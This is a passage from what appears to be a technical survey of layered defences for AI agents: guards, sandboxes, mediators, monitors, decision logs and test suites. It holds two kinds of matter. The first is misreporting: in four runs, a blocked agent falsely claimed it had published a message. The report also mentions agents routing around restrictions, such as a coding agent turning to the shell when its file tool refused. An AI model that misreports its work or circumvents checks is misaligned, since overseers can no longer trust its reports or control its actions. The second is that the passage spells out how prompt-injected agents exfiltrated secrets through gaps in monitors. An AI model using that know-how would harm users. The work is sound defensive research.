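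The 210 defended runs produced only two unauthorized effects, so both apparently came from those two calls, while the audit was off. An auditor who saw two failures in 70 runs would probably blame the review's judgment, although the review seems never to have received the calls. AttriGuard also blocks many authorized actions, so it might have blocked some of the 15 harmless calls if it had reviewed them. Fixing the fault could therefore lower the number of tasks that the agent completes.

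Live runs differ in many ways, so Ahad and colleagues isolated the cause in a controlled test. They kept the privileged call the same and changed what came before it:

| What came before the call | Next audit |
|---|---|
| An ordinary result | Ran |
| An intervention that returned only empty results | Skipped |
| The same intervention, with a local patch installed | Ran |

This is good evidence for the mechanism in that version and configuration. It doesn't show that other versions have the fault, and two unauthorized effects are far too few to estimate how often an attacker could exploit it. A test suite that starts a fresh session for each call could not have found the fault, because it appears only on the call after an intervention. The fault was found after the fact and has been reported through responsible disclosure.

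Even without a fault, blocking a call changes what the agent does next. With conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorized proposals, and the authorized effect did not occur in any of those runs. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a restriction can lead an agent to act in a way nobody anticipated, much as Gemini CLI's agent turned to the shell after the file tool refused it.

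Some checks also alter the record that later steps depend on. AgentWatcher, a monitor that Ahad and colleagues tested alongside AttriGuard, uses a model to judge text that influenced a proposed action. In their setup, a positive verdict cancels the pending tool calls and deletes the earlier tool results from the conversation. If the shop ran a check that searched the conversation for signs of a planted instruction, it should give that check its own copy of the ticket, because an earlier detection could delete the evidence the check needs.

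### A mediator that reopened a closed route

A sandbox that blocks the network also blocks useful work. Builders can get around this with a mediator, a component outside the sandbox that sends approved requests on the agent's behalf. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) measured the effect of adding a mediator to a guard and a sandbox. Their guard checks each proposed call before the harness dispatches it. The main experiments, in November 2026, used a coding agent that had to edit files and sometimes upload a status report to an approved service.

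In the attack tasks, planted text contained instructions for the agent to send a secret somewhere or change a protected file. Singh and Srinivasa counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either of two test servers, if the agent contacted the forbidden server, or if a protected file changed. They checked this using saved files and the requests the servers received, not the controls' own logs. The first experiment had 110 runs and the second had 300, each split evenly across five configurations.

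| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first experiment | Benign successes, first experiment | Harmful attack runs, second experiment | Benign successes, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7/14 | 8/8 | 12/36 | 24/24 |
| Guard | 2/14 | 8/8 | 6/36 | 24/24 |
| Sandbox | 0/14 | 6/8 | 0/36 | 12/24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2/14 | 8/8 | 4/36 | 24/24 |
| The same, with a payload check | 0/14 | 8/8 | 2/36 | 24/24 |

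The sandbox stopped all observed harm, but every benign task that needed an upload failed. In the second experiment, all 12 benign runs that needed the network failed and all 12 local ones succeeded, so the 50% success rate reflects how many upload tasks the researchers included. If they had tested only local tasks, the sandbox would have appeared not to interfere with benign work.

Adding the guard and the mediator restored every upload but also let secrets out. The guard's rule checked where a request was going but not what it contained, so it approved requests that carried the secret to the approved service. Singh and Srinivasa describe this gap as "destination authorization is not payload authorization". With a sandbox and no mediator, such a request had no route out. The mediator sends approved requests directly from the host, without trying the sandbox first, so the guard's incomplete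 rule became the only control on outgoing data.

In the second experiment, the guard alone let through four disclosures and two changes to protected files. The full combination of layers prevented both file changes but still let through four disclosures. The sandbox could still protect files because file operations passed through it, but it had no effect on requests that went around it.

Auditing each part separately could easily have missed this. The guard correctly applied its rule, the sandbox correctly refused network access, and the mediator sent only requests that the guard had approved. Nobody had set up any of them to check the payload.

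### Adding a check on the payload

The last configuration in the table refused any request that contained registered text from the secret file. It stopped both disclosures in the first experiment and kept every benign upload working. In the second experiment, the secret still got out in two runs of the same task.

Singh and Srinivasa also tried the opposite approach of listing what the agent may send. They allowed one public status message in a few exact forms. This rule blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break in a form the rule didn't accept. In all four runs, the agent then claimed to have published the message. A revised rule that accepted several ways of writing a line break let both legitimate uploads through and still blocked both attacks. That result covers only four runs, and Singh and Srinivasa designed the revised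 rule after seeing the first one fail.

Such a list is practical only when the permitted messages are predictable. The shop could use one for refund requests, because each has an order number, an amount and a reason, and a mediator can check the first two against the order database. The shop couldn't list every acceptable reply to a customer.

To find out whether the problem came from their simple guard, Singh and Srinivasa ran another 80 tests with two existing tools. SafeAgents checks proposed calls with a scanner and a judge model, and OpenShell restricts what a running tool can reach. The researchers added their own mediator, so the results aren't evidence of a flaw in either product. The results followed the same pattern as before. With both tools and no mediator, two of four benign runs succeeded and none of the nine valid attack runs did harm. With the mediator, all four benign runs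 succeeded, but two of the seven valid attack runs delivered the secret.

SafeAgents also had a routing problem. Its scanner blocks calls with serious findings and can pass calls with less serious ones to the judge, but it never passes on a call with no findings. Neither of the two requests that delivered the secret reached the judge, so a better judge wouldn't have stopped them.

The judge received 18 calls but returned a verdict on only six, all of them blocks. The other 12 ended in an error, and SafeAgents blocked those calls because the researchers had set it to fail closed. When they later replayed the same inputs, the 12 failures recurred because the judge reached its limit of 256 tokens (pieces of text) before finishing an answer. With a limit of 2,048, it completed all 18 answers and blocked every call. A log that recorded only blocks would not have shown that 12 of the original blocks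 came from errors. Singh and Srinivasa left the 12 affected runs unscored.

The sandbox also masked the guard's contribution. OpenShell alone had no harmful attack runs, so adding SafeAgents couldn't improve on that result, and the comparison can't show whether SafeAgents was working. Because of this masking, a team might remove the guard as redundant and later add a mediator that needs it.

All of these experiments used one local model, tasks written by the researchers and two repeats of each. The attackers didn't adapt to the defences. Some attacks failed even with no controls, so not every zero in the table is due to the sandbox. In the two main experiments, some of the protection came from harness checks that ran before the sandbox. The rates are therefore weak evidence about other deployments. The mediator's effect is better supported, because a single delivered secret disproves the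 assumption that an approved destination makes a request safe.

### Skipping a check on purpose

AttriGuard's missing audit was an accident, but a builder may also decide to exempt some calls from a check. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a design that does this and reports results with and without the exemption. It checks each proposed action in up to four stages:

1. Fixed policy rules allow the action, block it or send it on.
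2. Pattern rules and a classifier examine it in parallel, and either can block it.
3. A separate language model evaluates actions that policy sends to it or that the classifier is unsure about.
4. A person decides what remains.

By default, the classifier skips seven types of action: writing, deleting, moving and copying files, sending email, sending messages and making HTTP requests. These actions still go through the pattern rules and then to the language model.

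Fokou sent 280 harmful and 50 legitimate actions directly to the checks, without an agent. With the exemption, the system blocked 277 of the harmful actions and none of the legitimate ones. With the classifier always on, it blocked all 280 harmful actions but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones.

The exemption doesn't account for that whole difference. The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks, and the language model caused the other four. Those four were on commands that take the same path in both configurations, and Fokou attributes them to variation in the model's answers. One of the three missed attacks, a command that lists environment variables, also takes the same path in both because shell commands aren't exempt, so the exemption probably didn't cause that miss. The other two were a file deletion and an HTTP request, which are exempt. So on these tests, the exemption prevented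 14 false blocks and let through about two attacks.

There is a good case for the exemption. The classifier learned from examples of planted instructions in text, not from agent actions, and it mistakes ordinary emails and file contents for attacks. Raising its threshold wouldn't help, because it returned the maximum confidence of 1.00 on the 14 legitimate actions it blocked. Fokou adds that people tend to disable a safety layer that interrupts their work. The exemption also keeps a replacement check in place, and an auditor can read the list of exempt types in the configuration.

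The first argument against it is that the actions on the list can leak data, through emails, messages and HTTP requests, or destroy data, through file deletion. The replacement also has a weakness. Its language model receives only the action and its contents, without the task or the conversation, so an attacker has less text through which to influence it. Fokou accepts that, as a trade-off, the model can't tell whether the user wanted an ambiguous deletion.

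The replacement can also reach its daily limit. By default, the language model evaluates at most 100 actions a day, after which the system relies on its first two stages. An exempt action would then face only the policy rules and the pattern rules, unless the classifier resumed or the system refused the action. An operator should find out which of these happens before relying on the exemption. The shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, so on a busy day it would reach a limit like this long before closing time.

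The results probably overstate how well both configurations work. Fokou used the test suite to find gaps, added deny rules and 17 patterns to close them, and then reported results on the same suite. Fifty legitimate actions are also too few to estimate the false-block rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of normal work, zero false blocks would be compatible with a true false-block rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

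The exemption is reasonable as long as the replacement check runs, and it could be temporary. Fokou suggests retraining the classifier on labelled agent actions. If an operator kept running the classifier on exempt actions in shadow evaluation, people could label the results, and those labels would show when an action type no longer needed its exemption.

### When every call is permitted but the sequence isn't

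Suppose a builder fixes the routing, checks payloads and removes every exemption, so that each call passes through every check and each check returns the correct result for that call. The agent can still break a policy, because some policies apply to several calls together.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested this with an agent that shares calendar information. The user's consent covered each disclosure but also set a limit on the total. They ran the agent, based on the model Qwen3-30B, 60 times under each of three conditions:

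| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22/60 |
| Compares each action with the stated purpose | 20/60 |
| Tracks the total disclosed so far | 0/60 |

The second guard made no measurable difference, because every disclosure fitted the purpose. The third guard stopped all the violations and blocked none of the 120 control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the frequency of the problem depends on the model.

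Kaptein and colleagues describe a version with two agents at a financial firm, one for advice and one for trading, which must not share certain information. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's answer may contain related information, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, so a check would need both agents' histories to find the violation. Asking a person to approve the last step may not help, since the violation may already have happened.

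A check on totals also has to run on every call it is meant to count. Suppose the shop limits refunds to $200 per customer per month but places that check after the allow rules. If the harness uses first-applicable, the allow rule approves each $45 refund and evaluation stops, so the later check never runs or adds the $45 to its total. A hijacked agent could send one customer twenty refunds, worth $900, while the total stayed at zero. The shop should apply the limit before the allow rules and calculate the total from the payment provider's ledger.

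### Violations that appear only when two runs are compared

Some violations can't be detected from a single run, even by a check that can read the run's full history. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers ten o'clock. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers eleven. Both times are free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference between them suggests that the private reason influenced the offer.

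The policy here is a condition on pairs of runs. For any two runs *a* and *b*:

if low(*a*) = low(*b*) and D(hi(*a*)) = D(hi(*b*)), then α(obs(*a*)) = α(obs(*b*))

Here, low is the task and other ordinary inputs, and hi is the sensitive context. D selects the part of hi the agent may use, such as which slots are free. The agent's output is obs, and α keeps the parts that matter to the policy. The condition requires two runs with the same task and the same permitted information to disclose the same thing.

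It follows that no check of single runs can detect a violation without raising false alarms:

1. Any run, compared with itself, has the same inputs and the same output, so it satisfies the condition.
2. Every single run therefore complies with the policy when considered alone.
3. A check that never flags a compliant run can't flag any run.
4. It therefore detects no violations.

The proof holds however sophisticated the check is, and an experiment with nine language models illustrates it. When the models judged the actions in such a pair one at a time, eight of them blocked nothing in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, and in one trial of a harmless control. When the same models judged both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. Pandey and colleagues also examined the published designs of six guardrails,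 without running their code, and found that none compares runs.

A builder can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every disclosure after the agent has read something private. The alternative is to compare runs, during operation or in an offline audit. The shop could give its agent pairs of tickets that differ only in a private note about the customer, and compare the refunds it proposes. A single difference could be chance, because a language model may answer the same request in different ways, so the shop would need many pairs. Even then, it would have only statistical evidence.

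The audit also has to compare the right thing. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way, their first analysis seemed to show a leak. They then read the outputs and found that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. The false result came from their software counting a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. After correcting this, they found no leak in 80 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

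Preventing an influence can be simpler than detecting it. If the assistant receives only a list of free slots, the reason a slot is busy can't affect which times it offers. Similarly, the shop can keep private notes out of the text its agent reads when deciding on a refund, though the agent will then make worse decisions in cases where the notes would have helped.

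## Recording which checks ran and which did not

Ahad and colleagues counted 18 privileged calls that AttriGuard let through without an audit. To do this, they had to know whether the audit had run on each call. A log of final decisions would have shown only that the calls were permitted. Similarly, the shop's classifier may have approved a $40 refund, abstained on it or never received it, and an ordinary log would record "refund permitted" in all three cases.

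### A status for every check

A record that separates these cases has one row for each check the operator expects to be in place, with one of seven statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Permit | The check ran and approved the call |
| Deny | The check ran and refused the call |
| Ask | The check ran and referred the call to someone else |
| No opinion | The check ran and abstained |
| Error | The harness called the check but got no usable answer |
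| Not asked | The harness had loaded the check but didn't call it |
| Not installed | The operator expects the check, but the harness hadn't loaded it |

"Not installed" is the hardest status to record, because a harness can't list a check it doesn't know about. If it builds the rows from the checks it has loaded, a classifier that failed to load has no row, and a reviewer can easily overlook that. The operator should therefore keep the list of expected checks outside the harness. The harness can then fill in the rows so that a crash never makes a check look better than it was:

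1. Enter "not installed" for every check on the operator's list.
2. Change this to "not asked" for every check the harness has loaded.
3. Just before calling a check, change its status to "error".
4. When the check answers, replace "error" with its verdict.

A "not asked" status also needs a reason, such as an earlier check's decision or an exemption in a routing rule. An action that bypassed the enforcement point has no record, so it has no status.

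### A refund that the second check denies

Suppose the agent requests a $600 refund on an order for which the customer paid $640. The shop's five checks run in their original order under first-applicable. The record could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Call identifier | `refund-call-7f31` |
| Tool and time | `issue_refund`, 3 November 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |
| Hash of the proposed arguments | `b41e…09` |
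| Hash of the executed arguments | None |
| Harness version and combining rule | 2.8.1, first-applicable |
| Decision | Deny |
| Deciding check | Deny rules, rule `refund-over-500` |
| Reason for stopping | First definite verdict |
| Observed effect | No refund with this identifier in the payment ledger at 14:30 UTC |

| Check | Version | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument-checking hook | 4.2 | No opinion | Amount is positive and below $640 |
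| Deny rules | Revision 118 | Deny | Amount is above $500 |
| Allow rules | Revision 118 | Not asked | Already decided |
| Injection classifier | Model 3, prompt 12 | Not asked | Already decided |
| Human approval | Queue settings 5 | Not asked | Already decided |

If the classifier had failed to load that morning, its status would have been "not installed" and the decision would have been the same. A status of "not asked" doesn't show that the classifier works, either.

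A hash is a short value computed from data that changes if the data changes. The record can store two hashes of the arguments because a hook can rewrite them after an earlier check, so the tool may receive different arguments from the ones that were checked.

The harness should log the decision before the tool runs and the outcome afterwards, so that a crash in between leaves a decision with no outcome in the log. The procedure in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) does this, but if a policy requires approval and the reviewer refuses, it returns an error without logging the refusal. The log then contains only the request for approval, as it would if the system had crashed while waiting.

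*Brain API* (2026) roughly measures what a fuller record adds, using six questions that an auditor might ask after the fact, such as what else the system considered and whether a compliant alternative was available. An auditor could answer two of them from a conventional log with one proposal and one verdict, and all six from the paper's own decision record. The comparison favours the new record because the same researchers designed it and chose the questions. They also recomputed the system's choice from the record alone in 10 out of 10 cases. That test took the recorded policy results as given, so it shows that the records were consistent but not that the policy verdicts were right.

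### Governed MCP's six layers and single verdict

Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, describes a gateway inside the kernel of an experimental operating system. It checks each MCP tool call in six layers:

1. Validate the call against the tool's schema.
2. Check whether the agent's trust tier allows the tool.
3. Apply a rate limit.
4. Search the arguments for known attack patterns.
5. Have a language model judge whether the call is dangerous.
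6. Compare the call with 12 policy principles.

A deny at any layer ends the evaluation. The gateway's record contains the time, agent, tool, argument hash, deciding layer, verdict and the hash of the previous record. The last of these turns the log into a hash chain. If *rₙ* is the rest of the *n*th record and H is the hash function, the record's hash is

*hₙ* = H(*rₙ*, *hₙ*₋₁)

Anyone who edits an old record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next record. This makes tampering evident, but it can't recover the verdicts of layers that the call never reached:

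1. Suppose layer 2 denies a call, so the gateway doesn't run layers 3 to 6.
2. Layer 5 might have judged the call dangerous, or it might have judged it safe.
3. The gateway writes the same record in both cases, because no field depends on layer 5.
4. Identical records have identical hashes, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by examining the chain.

Because the order is fixed, a denial at layer 3 means that layers 1 and 2 passed the call and layers 4 to 6 didn't run. But a reader has to know which numbering the record uses, and the record has no version field. Layer 5 is the language model in Son's paper but the policy principles in the shipped code, where the model is layer 4. The code also has a lockdown check before layer 1 and a kill-switch check between layers 2 and 3.

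Errors are harder to identify. If the model is unavailable, the gateway denies every call that reaches the model check. Son writes that the gateway logs every decision, but in the published algorithm this branch returns a deny without adding a record. If the code follows the algorithm, the chain has no record of these denials. If it instead adds a record with the listed fields, an outage looks like a series of dangerous calls in the log. An operator could check by unloading the model and sending one harmless call.

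A permit can also hide a warning. If the model classifies a call as dangerous with a confidence between 0.70 and 0.90, the gateway logs a warning but lets the call continue. If the last layer also passes it, the chain records an ordinary permit.

A count of deciding layers also doesn't show how much each layer contributes. Son tested the gateway on 101 calls, 37 of them dangerous. The full gateway blocked 30 of the dangerous calls, but it blocked 31 without the pattern search and only 10 without the model. The log would list the pattern search as the deciding layer for every call it denied, even though the other layers blocked at least as many dangerous calls without it.

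Hash chains can also miss deleted records. Son's gateway starts a new chain at each reboot, so deleting one session's entire chain doesn't break any links in the others. *PerceptFence* (2026), a paper on assistants that watch a shared screen, reports that its chain passes verification when the log is empty or the latest entries are missing. The shop could number its records and regularly send the latest number and hash to a system where the harness can't change them. A reviewer could then detect missing records up to the last number sent.

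### What policy engines report

Cedar evaluates every policy it receives, so "not asked" can't apply to any of those policies, but its response doesn't report every result. In an example from Cedar's documentation, Jane asks to view a photo tagged as private. One `permit` policy and one `forbid` policy match her request, and two other `permit` policies don't. Cedar denies the request and lists only the `forbid` policy in its response, so a reader can't distinguish the overridden `permit` policy from the two that didn't match. If no policy matches, the list is empty. The application may also select which policies to give Cedar, so a policy could be missing from the list because Cedar never received it.

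Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a larger record that includes a decision identifier, the revision of the policy bundle, the input and the result. The record can also list the rules that evaluated successfully, but only if they have identifiers or labels. Whole events may be missing, because the engine drops events that exceed a configured rate limit and operators can write rules that filter events out. One example in the documentation drops every permit from a particular rule.

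XACML engines can optionally return a list of policy identifiers. In OASIS's *Proposed functional enhancement* (2008), Lockhart suggested returning the policies that the engine had found applicable, and warned that optimization might leave some out. By 2016 the standard required engines that offered the list to include every policy "found to be fully applicable", whether its effect was permit or deny. The list would therefore include an overridden permit, which Cedar omits.

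Existing engines built the list in different ways, so Lockhart proposed looser wording in OASIS's *Proposed Erratta realating to &lt;PoliciyIdentifierList&gt;*. It would let an engine list every policy it had evaluated, or every policy in force, as long as the list included all those that contributed to the decision. He saw no harm in the extra names, but they do some harm in an audit of skipped checks, because a list of every policy in force doesn't show which ones the engine ran.

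| Record | What it lists | Why a check may be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's response | Policies that determined the decision, and policies that failed | It didn't match, a `forbid` overrode it, or the application didn't supply it |
| Open Policy Agent's log | Successful rules with an identifier or label | It didn't succeed, never ran, has no identifier or label, or wasn't loaded |
| XACML's list, 2016 wording | Policies found fully applicable | It didn't apply, the engine stopped early, or the engine didn't have it |
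| Governed MCP's record | The deciding layer | It passed the call, or the gateway didn't ask it |

None of these records can replace the seven statuses. The harness has to add them, since only the harness knows which components it called.

### Comparing decisions with effects

A decision log doesn't prove what happened after each decision. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents on a user's own machine, calls its log "a ground-truth record of agent execution". In a benchmark, the log captured all 50 decisions and the mechanism behind each. But a permitted command may have failed, and a blocked agent may have reached the same file by another route. In Governed MCP, six system calls that reach a resource don't yet pass through the gateway, so the gateway's chain has no record of them. Only an independent source, such as the kernel's events or a payment ledger, can confirm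 what a decision led to.

The code in *policy_gate.rs* (2026), part of the open-source agent Zeph, shows how such claims can mislead. When a policy allows a call, the gate logs the result as "Success" before the tool runs, and doesn't change the entry if the tool then fails. When the session's risk level is critical, the gate refuses every call without consulting the policy. It gives the reason as `trajectory_critical_downgrade`, which suggests that the policy had allowed the call and the gate overrode it. Each entry also has a field for the decision of an adversarial policy check, which this gate always leaves empty, so a reader can't tell whether the agent skipped that check or never had it.

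*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this confusion by recording decisions, generated calls, dispatch events and state changes separately. In its tests of workflows with an approval step, an "approve" decision must lead to the protected effect, and a "reject" decision must prevent it. A refusal message sent after a rejection doesn't count as a violation.

The shop can do something similar by sending the call identifier to the payment provider as the refund's reference. A separate program then searches the ledger for that reference and fills in the observed effect. Three mismatches need attention:

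| Harness's record | Ledger | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Refund paid | The enforcement point ignored the verdict |
| Permit | No refund | The tool failed, or the payment is still pending |
| No record | Refund paid | The action bypassed the checks, or the record is missing |

### When the evidence can't identify the failed layer

After an incident, somebody will want to know which layer failed. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTriage*, built a program that names a layer only if the trace contains specified evidence. It works from the trace and a policy fixed before the run, without using a language model:

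1. Join each attempted action to its result through a shared call identifier. If the result is missing, don't assume that the action succeeded.
2. Select the latest action with a result, or the latest attempt if there are no results. Follow the recorded links back to what led to it. Two events aren't linked just because one came after the other.
3. Compare the action with the policy. If essential evidence is missing, return "Unknown / Insufficient Trace".
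4. If the agent attempted or completed a forbidden action, apply six rules in a fixed order, each for a different kind of defence. Report the first two layers whose rules have the required evidence, or abstain if none does.

For example, one rule attributes a failure to the layer that separates trusted instructions from outside text only if there is a recorded link from the outside text to the dangerous argument. If a ticket mentions $600 and the agent then requests a $600 refund, the matching number isn't enough to blame that layer.

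Ying and colleagues tested the program on 120 cases from five agent runtimes, using labels that human annotators had agreed on. The full diagnosis and its evidence were correct in 85.8% of cases, compared with 68.3% for a language model used to judge the same traces. About 3.6% of the program's claims lacked support. There is less evidence on how well the program can identify which layer was at fault. On 30 cases, it scored 0.833 out of 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.690 to 0.927.

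Abstaining doesn't solve the problem of skipped checks. Under another of the six rules, the output guardrail is at fault if a forbidden action ran without a blocking decision. This applies whether the guardrail approved the action, never received it or wasn't installed. Ying and colleagues use the label to identify the layer that needs repair, but the repair could be improving the classifier, changing the order of the checks or installing a missing package. Recording a status for each check would help narrow down which repair is needed.

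The program also can't detect an event that its instruments didn't record. Two of the five runtimes didn't provide call identifiers, so the researchers' software had to create them. A builder can avoid that weakness by having the harness assign an identifier to every call and a new one to each retry.

### Replaying a skipped check later

A reviewer who finds "not asked" beside the classifier may want to run it on the old refund. To do that, the shop must have stored:

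- the full arguments, in the form the check would have received
- anything else the check reads, such as the ticket, order data, earlier steps, counters and the time
- the exact version of the code and rules
- for a model, its version, prompt, sampling settings and limit on output length

Deterministic rules are easy to replay because the same input always produces the same verdict. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* claims that its policy engine is deterministic, but the engine also reads budgets and past calls, so those have to count as input. The shop's $500 rule needs only the refund amount, but the shop's hook also needs the amount the customer had paid at the time, which a later refund may have changed in the database.

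Open Policy Agent can save the results of functions whose answers vary, such as web requests, so that decisions can be replayed later. If an event is too large to upload, it drops these saved results and sends the rest. Decisions that depended on a large web response are therefore the most likely to be impossible to replay.

Other logs don't keep enough of the arguments. Governed MCP records only a hash, which can confirm that a stored copy is genuine but can't be used to recover the arguments. Zeph keeps only the first 497 characters of arguments longer than 500, so an attacker could put the harmful part after that point.

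Replaying model-based checks is less reliable. A vendor may have withdrawn the model, and a newer version is in effect a different check. Even the same model may give different results, as it did in Fokou's tests. However, the judge that Singh and Srinivasa replayed repeated all its failures.

Son's results suggest that verdicts can change between runs even when the gateway reads a single score from the model instead of sampling text. The gateway blocked 31 dangerous calls without the pattern search and 30 with it, although the pattern search can only deny calls, so removing it shouldn't increase the number blocked. At least one other verdict must have changed between the runs, and Son doesn't explain why.

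Before relying on a replay, the shop should therefore replay some refunds that the classifier did judge and measure how often the new verdict matches the recorded one. It can't replay a supervisor's judgment the same way, because the supervisor may already know how the case ended. Live shadow evaluation avoids some of these problems by running the check while the original inputs and model are still available.

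The stored inputs can be sensitive, since a ticket may contain a customer's address or mention an illness. *PerceptFence* logs information about each decision but no screen text or speech, which protects users but prevents replay. Open Policy Agent can erase or replace chosen fields before it uploads an event, and it lists those fields in the record. A reviewer can then see which fields were changed but can't replay a rule that reads them.

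The shop could keep the statuses and hashes for years, but encrypt the arguments and tickets, store them separately, and delete them after 90 days. An ordinary hash wouldn't protect the arguments if the refund reason came from a short menu, because someone with a list of orders could hash every likely combination until one matched. The shop should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. After 90 days, a reviewer could still see that the classifier never ran on a refund, but could no longer find out what it would have decided.

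## Testing each check on its own and in combination

A record can show that the harness never ran the classifier on a refund, but not whether the classifier would have worked. To find that out, someone has to send test calls with known right answers through the stack. A badly chosen test call can pass even when the check it targets is broken.

Suppose the shop's security team tests the classifier with a $600 refund and a ticket that contains a planted instruction. The harness refuses the refund, and the team records a pass. But the deny rules refuse every refund above $500, so the harness would have refused this one even if the classifier's access key had expired. This is called masking. When two checks would each deny a call, removing either one leaves the result unchanged, so the result doesn't show whether a particular check works.

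If the harness ran every check on the $600 refund and logged each verdict, the team could see that both the deny rules and the classifier denied it. The team would then know that the classifier detected the planted text, but not whether the harness would have acted on the classifier's verdict. To test that, the team would need a call that only the classifier denies.

### Five calls instead of sixteen

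Suppose *n* checks can veto a call and the harness combines them under deny-overrides. Let *dᵢ* be 1 if check *i* would deny a given call and 0 otherwise. If something permits the call, the decision is the largest of *d*₁ to *dₙ*, where 1 means refused.

1. Deleting check *i* sets *dᵢ* to 0.
2. If *dᵢ* was already 0, the decision stays the same.
3. If another check also denies the call, the largest value is still 1, and the decision stays the same.
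4. Deleting check *i* therefore changes the decision only on calls that check *i* alone denies.

Each check needs a test call that only it denies. A call that only the hook denies can't also be one that only the classifier denies, so four checks need four calls. A harness that refused every call would pass all four tests, so the suite also needs a fifth call that no check denies.

Four checks that each may or may not deny have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The suite omits 11 of them, all with two or more denies. If an extra deny can never turn a refusal into a payment, the four single-deny tests already show that those 11 combinations are refused. With ten checks, the same approach takes 11 calls instead of 1,024.

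Software engineers call this pattern modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, and aviation standards require it for the most critical flight software. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

The derivation assumes that one check's verdict doesn't depend on what another check did earlier. AttriGuard broke this assumption when one of its interventions switched off the next audit. The team should therefore run the suite in a single session, in several orders, as well as in a fresh session for each call. The derivation also assumes that the harness keeps running checks until the decision is settled. An allow rule that ends evaluation too early breaks that assumption, and the shop needs a sixth call to detect it.

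### A suite for the refund tool

Suppose the shop uses the nested arrangement, where the supervisor sees only what the other four checks leave undecided, and the enforcement point fails closed. The team works in the payment provider's test environment, as in the readiness test, and replaces the supervisor with a stand-in that returns a preset answer.

| Test | Refund and ticket | Stand-in's answer | Expected result | Check that alone denies it |
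|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $120 on a $150 order, honest ticket | Approve | Paid | None |
| More than paid | $120 on a $90 order, honest ticket | Approve | Refused | Hook |
| Over the limit | $600 on a $640 order, honest ticket | Approve | Refused | Deny rules |
| Planted | $120 on a $150 order, planted instruction | Approve | Refused | Classifier |
| Declined | $120 on a $150 order, honest ticket | Refuse | Refused | Supervisor |
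| Small planted | $40 on a $60 order, planted instruction | Approve | Refused | Classifier, although an allow rule permits it |

The team can check the suite by deliberately breaking the stack:

| Change to the stack | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| Delete the hook | More than paid |
| Delete the deny rules | Over the limit |
| Delete the classifier | Planted, small planted |
| Replace the supervisor with automatic approval | Declined |
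| Delete the supervisor and put nothing in its place | Clean |
| Delete the allow rules | None |
| Go back to the original first-applicable order | Small planted |

The sixth call matters, as the last row shows, because the other five tests pass in the original order. A team with only those five would have approved the stack in which 9,700 of 10,000 refunds never reached the classifier. The two tests with planted text also help locate a fault. If only the small one fails, the routing is probably wrong, but if both fail, the classifier or its connection to the harness is broken.

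Deleting the supervisor makes the clean test fail because no remaining check permits a $120 refund, so the enforcement point refuses it. The declined test still passes because the refund is refused either way.

None of the six tests detects missing allow rules, because none needs an allow rule to get the right result. A seventh call, an honest $40 refund with the stand-in set to refuse, does detect them. The shop should pay this refund, but without the allow rules it would go to the stand-in and fail. Losing these rules wouldn't let an attacker in, but it would give the supervisor thousands more refunds to review.

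A stand-in tests whether a refund reaches the supervisor and whether the harness carries out the decision, but not the supervisor's judgment. The team can also first replace the classifier with a few lines of code that deny any ticket containing a marked phrase, so that the routing tests give the same result every time.

The real classifier needs separate tests with many different planted instructions, each repeated many times. Even if it denies one ticket 20 times out of 20, at 95% confidence its true denial rate for that ticket could be as low as 86%.

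*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) switched nine security mechanisms on and off in six real coding harnesses, using 23 coding tasks with malicious material planted in the environment. Over 2,500 trials with one model, it measured separately whether the agent completed its task and whether the attack took effect. Turning on automatic approval raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. Network isolation cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8% but lowered task completion by 24.5 percentage points.

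Read-only mode cut attack success by only 7.5 percentage points, from 8.3% to 0.8%. This doesn't show that it is weaker than network isolation, because few attacks succeeded even with read-only mode off. An on/off comparison measures what a mechanism adds to a particular stack under particular attacks, which is why OpenShell could hide the effect of SafeAgents.

### Counting the rules that tests reach

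Policy coverage is the share of a policy's rules that the test calls trigger. Low coverage means that many rules are untested. High coverage is weaker evidence, because a test can trigger a rule whose verdict doesn't change the outcome. For example, if the harness runs every check, the $600 refund with planted text triggers both the deny rules and the classifier, but this doesn't show that either is needed.

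The calls reported as passing a test can also include some that never reached the check. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents against manipulative customers. One of the defences, Tool-Guard, uses fixed rules derived by hand from a retailer's policy. Before the main runs, a checker replayed 116 legitimate calls. Tool-Guard blocked none of them, but only 27 reached a guard. The guards apply to calls that change something, so the other 89 were presumably lookups.

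Those 89 calls provide no evidence about whether the guards block legitimate work, so the result is zero false blocks in 27 calls, not 116. If the calls were a random sample of legitimate work, zero in 27 would be compatible with a false-block rate of up to 10.5% at 95% confidence, compared with up to 2.5% for zero in 116. The calls weren't a random sample, so even the 10.5% figure is only a rough guide.

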